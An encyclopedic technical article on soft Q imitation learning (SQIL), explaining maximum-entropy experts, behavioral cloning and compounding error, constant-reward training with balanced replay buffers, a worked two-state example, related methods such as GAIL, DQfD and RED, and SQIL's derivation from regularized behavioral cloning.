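# Soft Q imitation learning with constant rewards and its relation to regularized behavioral cloning

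## Imitation learning, soft Q-functions and behavioral cloning

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a skill from records of an expert exercising it. The expert may be a person or another program. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) proposed one such method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), as a way to use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, in tasks for which nobody has specified a reward. The agent gets a reward of one for every recorded step of the expert and zero for every step of its own. The argument that such a crude rule works depends on a particular model of how experts choose their actions and on a known weakness of behavioral cloning, the simplest imitation method.

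### Decision processes, demonstrations and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least zero and below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37 percent of its value. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

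In imitation learning, the agent learns from a finite set of expert transitions (s, a, s′) instead of a reward. In the SQIL setting, it can also act in the environment and observe the results, but it does not know the transition probabilities and cannot query the expert further.

The theory uses discounted sums over infinitely many time steps, but many tasks end, for example when a car leaves the road. Adding an absorbing state extends the theory to these tasks. This is an extra state that the process enters when the episode ends and never leaves.

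The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, multiply this by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one; other writers average over time without discounting. A policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)·R(s,a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every possible reward. The measure also determines the policy, at least in the states that the policy reaches, because dividing ρ_π(s,a) by its sum over the actions in s gives π(a|s). Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on this to treat imitation as the problem of finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's.

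### The maximum-entropy expert

Experts do not always take the same action in the same state. In the maximum-entropy model, this variation arises because the expert maximizes expected discounted reward plus the entropy of its choices. The entropy of a choice, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, the log of the number of actions, when all are equally likely. Such an expert acts almost at random when the choice hardly matters, but becomes nearly deterministic when a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

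Let Q(s,a), the soft Q-function, be the expected discounted reward plus future entropy after taking action a in state s. In state s the expert then picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

subject to their summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) minus a constant that is the same for every action. Normalizing gives

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′)

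This is the Boltzmann policy: the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Putting it back into the expression above gives the best achievable total, the soft value of the state:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The soft value V(s) is a smoothed maximum. It is never below the largest Q-value in the state, and Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that it exceeds that value by at most the log of the number of actions. With two actions worth 2 and 1, V is about 2.31 and the expert takes the better action 73 percent of the time. With values of 20 and 10, V is barely above 20 and the expert almost never takes the worse action. Taking logs of the Boltzmann policy gives the identity log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which much of the later analysis relies on.

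The Q-values in different states depend on one another through the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted soft value of the next state. For a given bounded reward, exactly one bounded Q satisfies the equation, because applying the right-hand side to any two candidates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the same Q from any starting guess.

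So far, the weight on entropy, called the temperature, has been one. Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by k.

The model assumes less about the expert than it might seem to. Economists have long used a different model, dynamic discrete choice, in which the decision maker strictly maximizes but the appeal of each option includes a random shock that only the decision maker observes. Kang proves that when the shocks follow the standard Gumbel distribution, centered and with unit scale, the two models lead to the same equations and the same behavior, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of data. The one real restriction is that finite Q-values give every action some probability, so an expert who never deviates fits the model only in the limit, as the gaps between Q-values grow without bound.

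### What behavioral cloning fixes and what it leaves open

Behavioral cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the expert's action. The standard loss is the sum of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations. If a network represents Q and the policy is the Boltzmann policy of that Q, the identity above turns the loss into

ℓ_BC = Σ over demonstrated (s,a) of [ −Q(s,a) + V(s) ]

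Training raises the Q-value of the demonstrated action and, through V(s), lowers the Q-values of the other actions in the same state. Adding a number c(s) to every Q-value in a state s raises the soft value by exactly c(s) and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions within a state. For example, if an expert at some junction turns left nine times in ten, the best fit puts the Q-value of "left" above that of "right" by log 9, or about 2.2. The two values could equally be 2.2 and 0 or 102.2 and 100. Kang shows that, with unlimited data, the minimizers are exactly the Q-functions that reproduce the expert's probabilities in the states the expert visits. If each demonstrated state comes with a single action, as is common when observations are images, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no gap is best.

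The loss has no term for states that don't appear in the demonstrations. If Q were a table, its entries for those states would keep their initial values. A neural network does extrapolate to them, because all states share its weights, but the loss does not penalize errors there.

The next state s′ is also absent from the loss, and with it any information about where actions lead. Reddy and colleagues conclude that BC does not in general produce a valid soft Q-function, meaning one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward. Taken literally this is too strong. Rearranging the equation gives, for any Q whatever, a reward that makes it correct:

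R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

This is the implied reward, and Garg and colleagues prove that the correspondence is one to one. BC does nothing to keep the implied reward reasonable. Raising all Q-values in a single state by 100 leaves the policy unchanged but raises the implied reward of every action in that state by about 100, and lowers that of any action leading there from another state by up to 100γ. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's behavior would not determine the reward, because rewards that differ by Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], for any function Φ of the state, produce the same policy. Choosing among them requires something beyond the BC loss, and Reddy and colleagues derive SQIL by penalizing large implied rewards.

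### Compounding error

The gap in the loss causes harm only when the agent leaves the demonstrated states, which it often does. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player's joystick. The track floats in space, and a kart that drifts too far falls off. Training on more human laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were nearly all alike and a competent driver who stays in the middle of the track never shows how to get back from the edge. A slight steering error takes the kart to a position slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where the controller steers a little worse, and the errors compound until the kart falls off.

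Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the probability that the agent errs in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between zero and one. The bound grows with T² rather than T because the agent may never recover from its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for an agent that never recovers. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the agent then loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it loses on average about 5 steps in a task of 100 and about 368 in a task of 1,000.

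These are worst cases, and there is some dispute about how often practice resembles them. Ross and colleagues show that error grows only linearly with task length under their method, DAgger, when the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. In DAgger, the expert labels the states that the agent reaches by its own driving, and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off the track. SQIL does not have such labels. According to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding appears milder when states and actions are discrete, and changing the loss function may then be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. Compounding is worse in continuous control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, in one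 setting, a policy that uses only the current state meets a standard bound on its supervised error, yet that error can grow as 2 to the power of the task length. A low BC loss is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how well the agent will drive.

### Learning a reward with a discriminator

An agent that can practice in the environment can instead learn from a reward for being where the expert would be. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The two networks train in alternation. With an ideal discriminator, this minimizes a distance between the two occupancy measures (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, less an optional entropy bonus), so the agent is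 rewarded for returning to the expert's states as well as for copying the expert once there. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while BC never passed 60 percent of the expert's performance, although BC needed fewer demonstrations on an easier reaching task. However, GAIL used about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. The reward also changes whenever the discriminator does, so the agent has no fixed objective. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a further problem with a common form of the reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's confidence that a pair came from the expert. As D nears one, the reward rises steeply, and an overconfident discriminator can disrupt the agent's training. These difficulties led Reddy and colleagues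 to ask whether the reward needed to be learned at all. D2-Imitation, a later method covered in the same review, also limits reward learning. It trains its discriminator once, freezes it, and then uses it only to sort transitions into those with a reward of one and those with a reward of zero.

### Learning from stored transitions

The original GAIL is on-policy, meaning that each update uses trajectories the current policy has just produced. An off-policy method can learn from transitions produced by any policy. Q-learning methods are off-policy because the soft Bellman equation holds for each pair (s,a) separately, regardless of how the action was chosen. The agent can therefore store its past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it.

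Soft Q-learning, the algorithm underneath SQIL, takes a stored transition with reward r, computes the target r + γV(s′), and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and that target. Because the same network supplies both Q(s,a) and V(s′), each adjustment also moves the target. The common remedy comes from the deep Q-network, an earlier algorithm for discrete actions, which computes the target with a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated less often.

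The frozen copy also matters when transitions are random. A stored transition contains one next state, whereas the soft Bellman equation averages over all possible next states. Kang shows that the squared difference computed from a single sample exceeds the true squared error, on average, by γ² times the variance of V(s′). If a frozen copy supplies V(s′), this excess is constant and doesn't affect the current update. If the algorithm also differentiates through V(s′), the excess pulls Q toward functions whose soft value varies little across the possible next states, whether or not those functions are correct.

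The update can use transitions that the agent did not collect itself, so the expert's demonstrations can go into a replay buffer along with the agent's own experience. The demonstrations already contain s, a and s′, but they lack the reward r, which is needed to compute the target.

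## How SQIL assigns rewards and trains the agent

SQIL fills in the missing reward with one for the expert's transitions and zero for the agent's, then runs soft Q-learning as usual. Reddy and colleagues first released the method in 2019 as *SQIL: Imitation Learning via Regularized Behavioral Cloning*. The 2020 ICLR version is subtitled *Imitation Learning via Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*. The first version starts from BC with a penalty and reaches constant rewards as a convenient way to optimize something similar. In the abstract of the second, Reddy and colleagues start from the constant rewards, offer the link to BC as an interpretation, and call the paper a proof of concept.

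### The algorithm line by line

Algorithm 1 takes two constants (line 1): r_demo, the reward for expert transitions, normally one, and λ_samp, the weight of the agent's own transitions in the loss. The demonstration buffer is full from the start, and line 2 creates an empty agent buffer. Each pass through the loop then takes one gradient step on the Q-network (line 4). On every kth pass, the agent also plays an episode with its current policy (line 6) and adds the whole episode to the agent buffer (line 7). The first episode comes at pass k, after the gradient step, so the first k updates use only the demonstrations.

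Line 4 minimizes the loss

B(D_demo, r_demo) + λ_samp · B(D_samp, 0)

where D_demo and D_samp are the demonstration buffer and the agent buffer, and B(D, r) adds up the squared soft Bellman errors in a buffer D, with the same reward r in every transition:

B(D, r) = Σ over (s,a,s′) in D of [ Q(s,a) − (r + γV(s′)) ]²

When s′ ends the episode, Reddy and colleagues set V(s′) to zero. The two terms of the loss differ only in their reward and weight. The full loss is closely related to BC with a penalty on the implied reward, although neither term compares the policy's probabilities with the expert's choices the way the BC loss does.

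The reward depends on which buffer holds a transition. In Algorithm 1, if the agent reaches a demonstrated state and takes exactly the demonstrated action, the transition goes into the agent buffer with a reward of zero. The network then trains on two records of the same state-action pair with different rewards. Published descriptions can mislead on this point. The 2020 abstract describes a reward of one "for matching the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state" and zero for all other behavior, which is an indicator reward that would reward the agent whenever it did what the expert did.

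### Balancing the two buffers

SQIL draws equal numbers of transitions from the demonstrations and from the agent's own experience. If it summed the loss over all transitions, as the formula is written, the agent's data would soon outweigh the demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and a million agent transitions, for example, a batch drawn at random from the combined data would contain about 2 percent expert data, and that share would keep falling as the agent collected more. The code in the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, fills half of each batch from one buffer and half from the other. The program therefore minimizes the average error in the demonstration buffer plus λ_samp times the average error in the agent buffer, whatever the buffers' sizes.

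Reddy and colleagues set λ_samp to 1 for the Atari games and the simulated robots, 0.01 for a car-racing game and 10⁻⁶ for a lunar-landing game. So the method still needs some tuning, even though nobody has to design a reward. The agent buffer has a fixed capacity and discards its oldest transitions when full, as is standard, but the demonstrations stay throughout training.

Line 4 of the pseudocode takes a plain gradient of the squared error, which would also differentiate through the target r + γV(s′). The DI-engine code instead holds the target fixed during each update, as is usual in Q-learning. The example in the DI-engine documentation sets the agent's rewards to zero but leaves the rewards in the demonstrations unchanged. This is harmless in CartPole, where the environment gives a reward of one per step. In most other tasks, the same code would train the agent on the true reward, which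 SQIL is supposed to do without.

### Choosing actions while collecting data

During an episode, the agent samples actions from the Boltzmann policy of its current Q-function instead of always taking the highest-valued action. DI-engine also applies the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with some small probability.

This randomness helps the agent correct errors as well as find new states. The target for a demonstrated transition includes V(s′), which depends on the Q-values of every action in s′, including actions never tried there. If the network overrates one of those actions, the error spreads back to earlier states in the demonstration, and the expert data cannot correct it. But the Boltzmann policy soon tries an overrated action when the agent reaches that state. This adds a transition to the agent buffer, with a reward of zero and the resulting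 next state, and later updates lower the action's value.

### Continuous actions

If the action is a steering angle or a motor torque, the sum in V(s) becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. For such tasks, Reddy and colleagues replace soft Q-learning with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a second network, the actor, to produce actions.

The identity log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) lets an actor estimate the soft value without computing the integral. It implies V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for every action a, so if the actor matched the Boltzmann policy exactly, one sampled action would be enough to compute the soft value. With an imperfect actor, the estimate is too low on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actor to the Boltzmann policy, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. SAC trains the actor to maximize the average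 of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), which is equivalent to minimizing that divergence.

The reward rule and the balanced batches carry over to SAC unchanged. SAC has no loss term that pushes the actor toward the expert's actions, so the demonstrations influence the actor only through Q. Researchers still use this version of SQIL as a baseline. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) drew half of each batch from demonstrations of the target task, 40 percent from the agent's own experience and 10 percent from demonstrations of other tasks. The demonstrations of other tasks were given a reward of zero, like the agent's data, and were included to cover more of the environment early in training. SQIL often converged sooner than the other methods tested. The paper attributes this to SAC, because the other methods used PPO, an on-policy algorithm that needs more interaction. The result is therefore weak evidence about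 the effect of the constant reward itself.

### A two-state example

Let the world have two states, A and B. In A the agent can stay, or leave for B. In B it can stay, or return to A. The expert starts in A and always stays, so the demonstrations consist of one transition repeated many times. Take a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of one, and suppose that the agent has tried leaving A, staying in B and returning from B, but that its buffer does not yet hold any stays in A. Staying in A then has a reward of one and the other three pairs have zero. The soft Bellman equations are

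Q(A, stay) = 1 + 0.9 V(A)
Q(A, leave) = 0.9 V(B)
Q(B, stay) = 0.9 V(B)
Q(B, return) = 0.9 V(A)

Only the difference D = V(A) − V(B) matters for the policy. Putting the four Q-values into the definition of the soft value and subtracting one state from the other leaves a single equation,

D = log(1 + exp(1 + 0.9D)) − log(1 + exp(0.9D))

Starting from D = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.62, then 0.74, and settles at about 0.762. The soft values are V(A) ≈ 11.70 and V(B) ≈ 10.94, and the rest follows:

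| State | Action | Reward | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 11.53 | 0.84 |
| A | leave | 0 | 9.84 | 0.16 |
| B | stay | 0 | 9.84 | 0.33 |
| B | return | 0 | 10.53 | 0.67 |

The agent returns from B two-thirds of the time, although the expert never visited B and no transition out of B has a positive reward. Returning has a higher value because it leads to A, whose value the demonstrations have raised.

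The agent learns to prefer returning from B only because the discount factor is above zero. With a discount of zero, both actions in B have a Q-value of zero, so the agent returns with probability 0.5, while in A it still stays 73 percent of the time. BC trained on the same data would do better in A, where it would almost always stay, but its loss would not determine its behavior in B.

Even in A, where the expert always stays, the agent leaves 16 percent of the time because a reward of one is modest next to the entropy bonus. If every reward were zero, entropy alone would give both states a soft value of log 2 / (1 − 0.9), or about 6.93, so more than half of each value in the table is unrelated to the expert. A larger reward, or equivalently a lower temperature, brings the agent closer to always staying.

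The agent's tendency to move toward A also weakens with distance. If we add a state C, where the agent can stay or move to B, and leave A and B unchanged, the agent moves toward A with probability 0.64 from C, compared with 0.67 from B. In a longer chain of such states, the probability gradually falls toward one half.

### Learning from a reward the agent has never collected

An agent trained on a sparse reward must usually find the reward by chance before it can learn anything, which can take a long time. SQIL avoids part of this problem because half of every batch already contains the reward. Suppose the agent in the example begins in B and has returned to A only once, at the end of an episode that ran out of time, so it has never stayed in A. Replaying the demonstrations raises Q(A, stay), and therefore V(A). This raises the target for the stored return transition, 0 + 0.9 V(A). The next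 time that transition appears in a batch, the agent becomes more likely to return to A, even though only the expert's demonstrations contain the reward.

In this example, the agent had to reach A once. If Q were a table, the agent would need at least one transition into a demonstrated state, since otherwise nothing would link its states to the expert's. Reddy and colleagues claim that SQIL can also work in random environments with continuous states, where the agent may never encounter a demonstrated state exactly. This depends on the network assigning similar values to similar states. A transition that ends near a demonstrated state then inherits much of that state's value, and the chain can start there.

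*Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) identifies a weakness in SQIL when the agent's starting state is very different from anything in the demonstrations. Almost every reward around the agent is zero, so it has little to guide it until exploration happens to bring it close to the expert's states, and discounting then limits how far back the value of those states propagates. The paper proposes a learned reward that also encourages the agent to resemble the expert in unseen states. This gives up SQIL's main attraction, not having to learn a reward, but the objection seems right. Replaying demonstrations means the agent doesn't have to find the reward by chance, but it still has to reach states near the demonstrations on its own.

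### The effective reward of a pair in both buffers

The two-state example stopped before the agent's own stays in A entered its buffer. Once they do, the pair (A, stay) appears with a reward of one in one half of the batch and a reward of zero in the other. Minimizing squared error then trains the network toward an average of the conflicting targets.

For a given pair (s,a), let d_E be its share of the transitions in the demonstration buffer and d_π its share of those in the agent buffer. Write y for γE[V(s′)], the discounted expected soft value of the next state. This is the same for both buffers, because where an action leads depends only on s and a. With r_demo = 1 and the target held fixed, the part of the loss that involves Q(s,a) is, up to a constant,

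d_E · (Q(s,a) − 1 − y)² + λ_samp · d_π · (Q(s,a) − y)²

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s,a) to zero gives

Q(s,a) − y = d_E / (d_E + λ_samp · d_π)

The left-hand side is the implied reward, so the pair behaves as if it had a single reward, called its effective reward, equal to the fraction on the right. The effective reward is one for pairs that only the expert has produced, zero for pairs that only the agent has produced, and in between for pairs that both have produced. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) gives the same account of SQIL in general terms: with labels of zero and one and a squared-error loss, the resulting reward is the expected label.

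In the example, d_E for staying in A is one. If half of the transitions in the agent buffer are stays in A and λ_samp is one, the effective reward is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Although each stored transition keeps a constant reward, the effective reward for a pair falls as the agent comes to behave like the expert, which weakens the incentive to continue. When λ_samp is one, the effective reward equals the probability that an ideal GAIL discriminator comparing the same two buffers would assign to the pair having come from the expert, even though SQIL never trains a discriminator.

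Reddy and colleagues are aware of the decay. They argue that balanced sampling keeps the effective reward for mimicking the expert at or above r_demo/(1 + λ_samp), and they advise stopping training once the squared soft Bellman error has converged. Balancing does help. With 20,000 expert transitions and a million of the agent's, it raises a perfect imitator's effective reward from about 0.02 to 0.5. But the bound can fail for individual pairs. The effective reward equals 1/(1 + λ_samp) exactly when d_π equals d_E, and it is lower for any demonstrated pair that the agent visits more often than the expert did.

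This can easily happen. Suppose the expert drives to a parking space and then waits, with a tenth of the demonstrated transitions coming from the approach and the rest from waiting. An agent that keeps circling back to repeat the approach may fill half its buffer with approach transitions. With λ_samp = 1, the effective reward for the approach is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, well below the supposed minimum of 0.5. For waiting, it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

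The claim does hold on average. When each demonstrated pair is weighted by how often the expert produced it, the mean effective reward is at least 1/(1 + λ_samp). This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the effective reward is a convex function of the ratio d_π/d_E and the expert-weighted mean of that ratio is at most one. In the parking example, the mean effective reward is 0.60. Low rewards for overused pairs are also not obviously a fault, since they steer the agent away from the approach and toward waiting, which it has neglected.

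A small λ_samp nearly eliminates the decay. At 0.01, the value for the racing game, the overused approach would keep an effective reward of 0.95. However, the agent learns how to return to demonstrated states from its own transitions, and a small λ_samp gives those transitions little weight when the network has to compromise between fitting them and fitting the demonstrations.

The formula needs two qualifications. The agent buffer includes transitions from earlier policies, so d_π lags behind the agent's current behavior. Also, in continuous tasks hardly any state-action pair appears in both buffers, so the averaging is across neighboring pairs to which the network gives similar values. A sufficiently flexible network could in principle fit the rewards of one and zero separately.

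### DQfD and the other constant-reward methods of 2019

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) had already kept demonstrations in a replay buffer. Its method, DQfD, trained an agent on Atari games using a buffer that permanently held human play, with the true rewards from the game. The agent trained first on the demonstrations alone and then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience, with proportions set by a prioritized sampling rule rather than a half-and-half split. Because it pursued the actual score, it could outperform the human demonstrators, and it did better than the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. SQIL has no information about the score and aims only to match the expert.

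SQIL's constant reward of one serves the same purpose as the supervised loss in DQfD, which forces the value of the demonstrated action above every other by a set margin. Hester and colleagues found this loss critical for pre-training to have any effect, because untried actions would otherwise have arbitrary values. SQIL has no such loss, so its reward separates the values only once the agent has tried the alternatives. In the two-state example, the value of staying in A exceeds that of leaving by 1 + 0.9D, or 1.69. One unit of this gap comes directly from the difference in rewards, and the rest comes from the better state that staying leads to.

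The method most closely related to SQIL appeared at almost the same time. In *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control*, Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi (2019) aimed to reduce the amount of interaction that GAIL needs. They used an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, estimated the values of actions without learning a reward function, and designed the policy to keep its actions within bounds. Their method was competitive with GAIL and used far less interaction. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a concurrent method with constant rewards, derived from inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behavior) instead of from BC. They see the agreement between the two separate derivations as a sign that the idea is promising, and present their own work more as further evidence for it than as a competitor.

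Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, combine the same three components but derive constants other than zero and one from theory. They define the reward as the logarithm of the probability that a pair came from the expert. Labels of one and zero would then give rewards of zero and minus infinity. To avoid the infinite value, they let the probability for the agent's pairs settle at one half, the point of greatest uncertainty. The agent's pairs then receive a reward of about −0.69, and the expert's receive zero.

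In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) objected that earlier attempts to reduce interaction with the environment had altered the original matching objective, sometimes in ways that drastically change which policy is best. In SQIL, this concern applies to d_π, which describes a buffer full of old behavior, whereas in GAIL it would describe the current policy's behavior.

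A third method from 2019, *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues), makes the reward independent of whether the expert or the agent acted. It starts from an idealized case in which the expert is deterministic and the actions are discrete. An indicator reward, which is one for every state-action pair the expert's policy can produce and zero for all others, would then let a reinforcement learner imitate the expert exactly. The agent also earns this reward when it acts as the expert would, so its incentive to imitate does not weaken as it improves. The indicator is of little use with continuous actions, because random exploration will almost never hit the expert's exact action and every near miss earns zero.

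Their practical method, RED, smooths the indicator. It trains a network to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, on the expert's pairs. The prediction error L(s,a) is small for pairs like those in the demonstrations and usually larger elsewhere, so exp(−σL(s,a)), with a suitable constant σ, is close to one near the expert's behavior and falls toward zero away from it. Unlike SQIL's reward, RED's is learned, but it is learned only from expert data and is fixed before the agent starts to practice. Wang and colleagues compared RED with GAIL on a one-step task and noticed that GAIL's discriminator treats everything the agent does as wrong, including the correct actions. SQIL does the same by giving all of the agent's actions a reward of zero.

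On simulated robots, with four demonstrations per task, RED matched GAIL on the one-legged Hopper (scores of 3,626 and 3,614) but scored much lower on HalfCheetah (3,072 against 4,516). On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, RED had to start from a policy trained with BC, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that a changing reward, like GAIL's, encourages exploration. RED's agent also sees a high reward only after it behaves like the expert itself, whereas SQIL's demonstration buffer gives the agent examples of rewarded behavior. In a driving task with one human demonstration, RED covered an average of 4,825 units of a 7,485-unit track before a collision, against 795 for GAIL. That comparison favors RED, which had an additional penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's data.

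Later work found limits to the fixed reward. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse, and *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) points to problems when the agent's first policy is far from the expert's. The second paper's method also models the agent's own distribution to encourage exploration early in training, so its reward, unlike RED's, depends on the agent's behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with random experts. If an expert sometimes takes every action, the indicator equals one everywhere and the reward contains no information. The original thought experiment has stronger support, since Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for a fixed reward of this kind when the expert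 is deterministic.

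## Deriving SQIL from regularized behavioral cloning

Reddy and colleagues also derive SQIL's rewards of one and zero from behavioral cloning (BC). They start with the BC loss, add a penalty on the implied reward and rearrange, which gives SQIL's loss plus one extra term. The rearrangement is valid under a few conditions, but the usual way of running SQIL violates some of them.

### A penalty on the implied reward

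Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) introduced the penalty in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*. They had earlier compared inverse reinforcement learning with classifiers, which predict the expert's action much as BC does. The classifiers did well when the true reward was informative at every step, but inverse reinforcement learning did better when the reward was sparse and actions were rewarded only much later. A classifier has no information about where actions lead, and that information matters most when rewards are sparse. Piot and colleagues therefore looked for a way to add it to a classifier, assuming that the unknown reward is zero almost everywhere.

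Their method, RCAL, gives each action a score q(s,a) and takes the action with the highest score. It minimizes the sum of two averages:

average over demonstrations of [ max_a ( q(s,a) + l(a) ) − q(s,a_E) ]
+ λ · average over transitions of | q(s,a) − γ max_a′ q(s′,a′) |

In the first average, a_E is the expert's action, and the margin l(a) is zero for that action and one for every other. The term is zero when the expert's action scores at least one higher than every alternative. The second average treats the scores as Q-values and penalizes the absolute size of the reward they imply, computed with an ordinary maximum instead of the soft value.

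The penalty includes the next state s′, so the scores now depend on the dynamics. For a transition that is not in the demonstrations, the classification loss does not oppose the penalty, so q(s,a) moves toward the discounted value of the next state. An action that leads back to a high-scoring demonstrated state therefore also gets a high score. Many reward functions would explain the expert equally well, and the penalty favors small ones.

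Piot and colleagues tested RCAL on a simulated three-lane highway with five demonstrations. With only the expert's transitions in the penalty, it drove better than the same classifier without a penalty. The gap became much larger when they added 100 short trajectories of random driving to the penalty. They found the same pattern on 100 randomly generated decision problems with a reward in one state out of ten. The advantage there was slight with expert transitions alone and large once the penalty included random behavior. Most of the benefit came from transitions the expert had not produced, which is some support for giving SQIL an agent buffer.

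### From the original penalty to the RBC loss

Reddy and colleagues combine the penalty with the BC loss and call the result regularized behavioral cloning (RBC):

ℓ_RBC = ℓ_BC + λ · B(D_demo ∪ D_samp, 0)

B is again the sum of squared soft Bellman errors. With a reward of zero, each error is the implied reward, estimated from one observed next state. The RBC algorithm is the SQIL algorithm with this loss in line 4.

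Reddy and colleagues describe two changes to the original penalty. They estimate it from samples, because they cannot enumerate a continuous state space, and they square it, because the absolute value is not differentiable at zero. Piot and colleagues also estimated their penalty from sampled transitions, but they fixed the sample in advance, whereas the RBC agent keeps adding transitions from its current policy. The RBC penalty therefore covers the states that the agent reaches during training. Reddy and colleagues also replace the margin loss with the log-likelihood and the maximum with the soft value. The derivation needs both replacements because it relies on the identity log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

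Penalizing squared rather than absolute reward changes which rewards the penalty favors. Suppose the rewards on three transitions must total three. The absolute penalty is three whether one transition gets all the reward or each gets one. The squared penalty is nine if one transition gets it all and three if each gets one. A squared penalty therefore favors spreading reward out, which is close to the opposite of sparsity. Reddy and colleagues describe SQIL as imposing a "sparsity prior". Its reward is sparse in the sense that most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, but it is the same for every transition in a demonstration.

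### Completing the square and telescoping

Let a demonstration consist of states s_0, s_1, …, s_T and actions a_0, …, a_(T−1), where s_T is the end of the episode. Write e_t for the implied reward of step t, computed from the next state that actually followed:

e_t = Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_(t+1))

Give the penalty a weight λ_demo on demonstrated transitions and λ_samp on the agent's. The RBC loss is then

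ℓ_RBC = Σ_demo [ V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t) ] + λ_demo Σ_demo e_t² + λ_samp · B(D_samp, 0)

The first sum is the BC loss. By the definition of e_t, the demonstrated Q-value equals e_t + γV(s_(t+1)), so each BC term splits into two parts:

V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t) = [ V(s_t) − γV(s_(t+1)) ] − e_t

The −e_t can now join the penalty on the same transition, and completing the square gives

λ_demo e_t² − e_t = λ_demo ( e_t − 1/(2λ_demo) )² − 1/(4λ_demo)

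The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The squared bracket is the squared soft Bellman error for a transition with reward 1/(2λ_demo). So the BC loss becomes a constant reward for every demonstrated transition, which equals 1 when λ_demo = 1/2.

The agent's transitions have a reward of zero, even when the agent does exactly what the expert did, because the BC loss doesn't include them and so there is no −e_t term to combine with the penalty. This explains why SQIL can give the same state-action pair a reward of one in the demonstration buffer and zero in the agent's buffer.

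The derivation requires a squared penalty. With an absolute penalty, the corresponding expression would be λ|e_t| − e_t. By itself, this expression decreases without limit as e_t grows if λ is below one, and is lowest at e_t = 0 if λ is above one. Neither case gives the agent a finite positive reward to learn from.

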